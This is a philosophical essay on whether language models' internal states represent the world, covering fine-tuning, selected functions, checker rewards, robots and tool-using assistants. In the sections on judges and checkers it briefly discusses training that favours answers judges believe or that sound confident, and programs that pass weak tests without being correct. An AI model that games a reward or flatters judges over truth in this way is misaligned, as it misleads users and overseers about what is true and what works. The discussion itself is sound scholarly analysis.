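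They add that the form of language partly reflects the structure of the world. "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them.

Williams argues that people often write about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This counts against treating words like the cell in a frog that fires when a fly is present. It is less of a problem for facts that many texts reflect. If Warsaw stood on a different river, many sentences about it would be different, even though most of their writers were somewhere else.

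Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the demand for direct causal contact. They use the philosopher Dennis Stampe's example of a barometer, whose reading represents a coming storm. A drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and neither causes the other. A theory of content therefore has to allow several kinds of causal connection.

The comparison with uranium is limited because someone who reads about uranium has already handled stones and metals, whereas a model trained only on text has only testimony. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence on testimony is a substantial difference from the biological case. The difference is decisive if testimony can only extend content that a creature already has, as Harnad's dictionary argument suggests, but not if information and the right function are enough for content. Much therefore depends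 on the argument about selection.

### Selecting for true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions that prediction may serve. Similarly, a heart muscle's proximate function is to contract, and its ultimate function is to supply the body with blood. They think fine-tuning can give a network's states ultimate functions that involve the world.

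Their simplest example is a set of answers that judges rank only by truth. Direct preference optimisation then trains the network on pairs of answers, a preferred one *w* and a rejected one *l*:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(P(w) / P₀(w)) − log(P(l) / P₀(l)) ] )

P₀ is an answer's probability before this training, and P is its probability now. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how far the network may move from its earlier behaviour. At the start P equals P₀, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If "Warsaw" becomes twice as probable and "Kraków" half as probable, and β is 1, the loss falls to −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

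Training therefore reinforces whatever states make "Warsaw" more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states persist because they carry information about Poland, which gives them the function of carrying it. A state that leads to a false answer has failed in this function, so the account allows for misrepresentation. They also believe that training for helpfulness and harmlessness works similarly, since whether advice helps or harms someone depends on more than the words.

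Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that links to the world through other people's words are no obstacle to content, but doubts that fine-tuning can supply the functions. He finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a model has content, when pretraining accounts for most of what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model is and whether it has content are separate questions, and that a small change to a network can still introduce a new standard of correctness.

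That answers the objection as stated, but a related worry is that pretraining presumably built the states that distinguish Warsaw from Kraków, and fine-tuning only changed how much they affect the answer. A defender can reply that selection often gives an old structure a new function. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly, and natural selection later preserved feathers for flight. Fine-tuning could likewise preserve a state for a new reason.

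Fine-tuning can give a network's internal states such functions only where it makes a difference, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains in which the tuning emphasised accuracy. Suppose no judge ever saw a question about a certain Polish village. If the network locates all places by one mechanism, training on other places may have given that mechanism a function that covers the village too, just as the function of a frog's cell covers flies that the frog's ancestors never met. If the network stores each location separately, fine-tuning has given the state for the village no such function.

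### What text prediction can select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining should favour states that track whatever the sentences describe. There are many more ways to describe the world than facts to describe, so a network can save space by storing the facts separately from the phrasings. With 1,000 cities and 500 ways of saying where a city is, it would need only 1,500 entries, instead of the 500,000 needed to memorise every sentence.

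Othello-GPT is their main example. They think its internal states for the squares acquired the function of tracking the board because this helped the network predict legal moves. They expect the argument to work only in limited domains such as games, which have fixed pieces and strict rules that ordinary conversation lacks.

Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection, because weight settings that lower the loss tend to persist, much as useful traits do. They don't think it matters for function that, unlike mutations, changes to the weights aren't random. That seems right, since animals don't learn by random changes either. They also consider the objection that a network trained to predict words can't represent the world. They reply that it may represent the world as a means of predicting words, and that the objection would threaten human cognition too, presumably because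 natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people represent much else.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how likely each hidden state was, in the geometric arrangement that theory predicts. The activations also carried information about tokens beyond the next one.

A diary makes the idea concrete. Suppose each day is wet or dry, and the weather stays the same from one day to the next with a probability of 0.8. The diarist mentions an umbrella on 90 percent of wet days and 20 percent of dry ones. Wet and dry are equally likely at first, and then the diary mentions an umbrella:

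P(wet today) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

P(wet tomorrow) ≈ 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69

P(umbrella tomorrow) ≈ 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.31 ≈ 0.68

A network that predicts the diary as well as possible needs the value 0.82 or an equivalent. It is natural to say that this value represents the chance that today is wet.

But the network computed the state from earlier entries, and training checked it only against later entries. If the diarist had invented the weather by the same rules, the text would have been the same, and so would the network. This suggests the state's function is to predict the diary. The frog is different because only flies or other food could have kept its ancestors alive. The argument from economy is good evidence that a network tracks the structure behind its texts, but weaker evidence that its states are about the things that happen to have that structure.

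Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss an imaginary case that shows how much their view depends on a network's history. One network is pretrained and then fine-tuned. Another is only pretrained but, by coincidence, ends up with identical weights. On their view, the second network lacks any content that the first owes to fine-tuning. If Poland moved its capital, both could answer "Warsaw" through the same computation, but only the first might be wrong about Poland. This will be hard to accept for anyone who believes that Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person formed by chance, has thoughts.

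Finally, they suggest that a prompt can set a task with a standard of success in the world. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired colour words with the numbers screens use to produce those colours. Even when all the examples were reds, GPT-3 could use them to predict the numbers for blues. Cojocariu considers this case even more clearly confined to language than the others. The numbers correspond to real colours, but they are also text. The network's weights also don't change while it reads a prompt, so it is doubtful that anything resembling selection happens.

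### Truth and what judges believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that after pretraining a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in judges' verdicts. The formula for fine-tuning contains no term for Poland, for example, and the location of Poland's capital affects training only by affecting which answer a judge prefers. The paper takes this to undermine the case that the states represent the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly warns that a language model has access to truths about the world only through people, who can easily distort them.

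Suppose judges rank pairs of answers to 100 questions, and they all believe the same wrong answer to ten of them. A network that always gave the true answer would win 90 comparisons, while one that always gave the answer the judges believed would win all 100. Training on these rankings therefore favours the answers the judges believe, even when those answers are false.

A network can learn to exploit the judges' mistakes only if they are predictable. If the mistakes are random lapses of attention, the network can't predict them, and the truth is its best guide to approval. If they are common misconceptions, the pretraining texts probably contain them too, and the network can learn to repeat them. Judges who can't check an answer may also prefer one just because it sounds confident. The verdict on grounding could therefore vary by topic, with some states selected for tracking facts and others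 for tracking opinions.

Training on human approval need not turn content towards human opinion. A trainer rewards a guide dog when she judges that it has stopped at a kerb, but the dog's state is about kerbs, not about her judgements. We can explain why she gave the reward by referring to the kerb. Coelho Mollo and Millière can make the same argument about a judge who prefers the answer "Warsaw" after checking an atlas.

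The dog has an advantage, however, because it can see the kerb. Its state responds to kerbs even when the trainer isn't paying attention, so it can be right when she is wrong. A model trained only on text gets all its information about Warsaw through people. It may still correct an individual judge by relying on better-informed writers, but it lacks a source of information independent of people, which contact with the world would supply.

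*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system doesn't have to be directed at the world to deal with it competently, at least where understanding is concerned. This is plausible for much of what language models do. People's beliefs about capitals are mostly correct, so a model that represented only those beliefs would still probably name Poland's capital correctly.

### Grounding as something organisms achieve

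Cojocariu objects to the whole approach because he sees grounding as an organism's encounter with things that matter to it. A cat tracking a mouse follows the mouse's position and speed, and the cat's body is organised around catching it. The cat needs no words for this, nor any representation that could be true or false. A child is connected to cats in the same way before she learns the word "cat", which then becomes coordinated with a pattern of experience she already has.

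On this account, a child first uses "dog" to label dogs she meets, and later learns to use it in sentences such as "Dogs are mammals". Language models have only the second use. Cojocariu thinks no amount of skill at using words in sentences can produce the first use, because text can't transmit a history of encounters.

He also argues that the theory of selected functions, which became credible because of animals such as frogs, is no longer convincing when applied to language models. Frogs go hungry when their detectors misfire. Language models are selected in training for producing adequate language, and their connection to the world is indirect, through the people who rate their answers.

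His positive view is partly about something other than referential grounding. A theory of referential grounding should explain what makes a representation correct or incorrect, and a cat's connection to a mouse can't explain that if the connection has no content. But one can accept his criticism about borrowed selection without accepting his view of organisms. That criticism is close to the argument of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* and faces the same difficulty with the guide dog.

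Wojciech Kryszak raises a related objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post. Engineers also tune simple devices, such as oven temperature controllers, until their internal states guide successful behaviour. People judge the success in both cases, so why should a language model's states have content if the controller's don't? One answer is that the controller's states may have very simple content, as edge cells do. The states also arose differently, since the controller's designer decided which quantity stands for the temperature, whereas nobody decided what a particular activation vector in a language model should stand for.

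### Rewards from a checker

Developers also train language models with rewards that no person hands out. The network writes several programs for a task, and a checker runs each one on a set of tests. In a simple version of this training, each attempt changes the weights θ by

Δθ ∝ (r − r̄) · ∂ log P(attempt) / ∂θ

where r is the attempt's reward and r̄ the average reward for the group. If one of four programs passes, the average is 0.25. The successful program then counts with a weight of 0.75, which makes it more probable, and each of the others with −0.25, which makes it less so.

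When a model is trained on code it writes, the reward depends on what happens when the program runs. Bender and Koller imagined a learner that sees only source code and never the results of running it, and this kind of training supplies some of those results. An internal state that tracks whether a list will be empty at some point in a program may persist because the programs it helps to write don't crash, whatever anyone believes about them. That makes it a better candidate for having content about something outside text than most states shaped by human judges.

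The standard is only as good as the checker. If the tests for a sorting program use lists of at most three items, a program that fails only on longer lists will pass. Training then selects for passing the tests, and correct sorting is one way to do that. In mathematics, a checker may compare the network's final answer with one that somebody worked out earlier, so the standard depends again on what a person believed. A formal proof checker avoids this by verifying that each step follows from the rules. But it works on symbols, so passing its check doesn't settle whether the network's states are about numbers or about strings of symbols.

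None of this directly supports the claim that a network's states for Warsaw are about the city. A network might have states about the behaviour of programs because training checked them against that behaviour, while its states for cities were still about what people write.

Training on computer tasks lets success depend on a wider range of things. Williams mentions ACT-1, a model that takes actions in a web browser, as an intermediate case between text-bound systems and robots. An agent might have to save a report in a certain folder, which a checker then inspects. If the agent stops because an internal state registered the report as saved, but the folder is empty, the error doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The file is outside the network, and the network's actions affect it.

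What an agent's states represent depends on its training environment. Suppose an agent learns to book train tickets on a copy of a railway's website, with no real trains involved. It earns a reward when the right entry appears in the copy's database, so training selects its states for their effects on the website. Training would give those states the function of tracking trains only if the reward depended on whether a passenger could travel.

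### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that sensors and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They give CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, as an example of a model that is trained on images but may lack grounding. One network turns each picture into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. They say that this procedure rewards matching and sets no clear further standard involving the world.

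This seems inconsistent with their argument about pretraining. If tracking the things that sentences describe is an efficient way to predict text, tracking the ships and dogs in photographs should be an efficient way to match photographs with captions. An image can also give CLIP information about a ship that the caption leaves out. So they either underestimate CLIP as a candidate for grounding or overestimate text prediction.

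Those who doubt that connecting a language model to a camera or robot grounds its representations have a stronger case when the system's parts don't learn from each other. Some vision-language models, such as Flamingo, connect an image network to an already trained language model and train only the connection. The language model's weights stay the same, so the camera adds nothing to whatever content its states have from earlier training. SayCan similarly uses a language model to direct a robot. The model breaks an instruction into steps that the robot can carry out, but nothing that happens to the robot changes the model. If the robot drops a sponge, the language model is no less likely to suggest the same step next time.

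Vision-language-action models learn from robot data. RT-2 starts from a vision-language model, which developers then train to turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. OpenVLA is built in much the same way. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, recent examples such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series learn from a mixture of images, text, recorded movements, readings from the robot's own body and task descriptions. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result.

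Some kinds of training link a network's states to success in the world more directly than others. A robot often learns by imitating recordings of a person who steered it. Suppose the operator moved the gripper 30 centimetres to reach a cup, and the network proposes 27. In a simple version, its loss is (30 − 27)² = 9, whether or not it would have grasped the cup. The network is scored against the operator's movement, as a language model in pretraining is scored against a writer's words. The cup still affects training, because the operator moved that far to reach it and the camera gives the network its own information about it. But the link to success is more direct when training also scores the robot's own attempts, because a missed cup then counts against whatever states led to the miss.

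A camera or a body is clearly not sufficient if it plays no part in what the network learns. It is less certain that neither is necessary. The best support for that claim probably comes from programs that are checked by running them, because a network can learn from the results with text as its only input and output. For states about cities, the claim depends on treating the judges' verdicts as the means by which the network learned to track the facts, rather than as what it learned to track.

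### Which part of a system carries the content

Many current systems combine a language model with search, stored notes and programs that run its code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use over time.

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków after an assistant has been trained. The assistant's weights still favour "Warsaw", but when someone asks for the capital, it searches the web, finds the new answer, saves it in a file and answers correctly. The next day it answers from the file without searching. Overnight, the assistant's only record of the new capital was a sentence in that file. The sentence was copied from one a person wrote, so its content looks derived, like that of a note on paper. Yet the assistant uses the file to guide its answers, much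 as it uses its activation vectors.

Here too the answer may depend on the history of each part. If developers trained the model to search and rewarded it for correct answers, the states that control searching could have the function of keeping its answers accurate. If they added the search tool later without further training, the combination resembles SayCan, and an engineer's plan explains why the parts work together. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that we may need a theory on which different components acquire content in different ways. This is sensible, but such a theory would also need a criterion for when the whole system is wrong. If the file contains "Kraków" but the weights make "Warsaw" the more likely answer, the assistant contains conflicting records, and it isn't obvious that either is what the assistant as a whole represents.

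### Contents that match no human concept

So far, the candidates for what a network's state represents have been things people have words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that what a network represents may be partly or wholly alien to us, because its training, its standards of success and the pressures on its states differ so much from ours. Even though people wrote its training texts, the network may track features that matter for prediction, reward or control without dividing the world up as people do.

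Othello-GPT is a mild example. Researchers had looked for states that distinguished black from white, but its states distinguished "mine" from "yours". People understand both distinctions. A harder case would be a state that tracks a country's capital when that city is famous and its largest city when the capital is obscure. Training might preserve this state if it helped with prediction and judges rarely noticed the errors. Probes for capitals and for largest cities would both do well on most countries. Researchers might call the state a faulty representation of capitals when it accurately represented something they had no name for.

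Errors are harder to identify if a network may be using a stranger concept than ours, because almost any apparent mistake could be a correct use of that concept. This is the disjunction problem, and training history only partly solves it. If judges penalised the answer "Sydney" for Australia's capital, training put some pressure on the relevant states to track capitals. But if nobody corrected the same kind of answer for Nigeria, nothing in the training history makes "Lagos" a mistake about capitals, unless the network handles both countries by the same mechanism.
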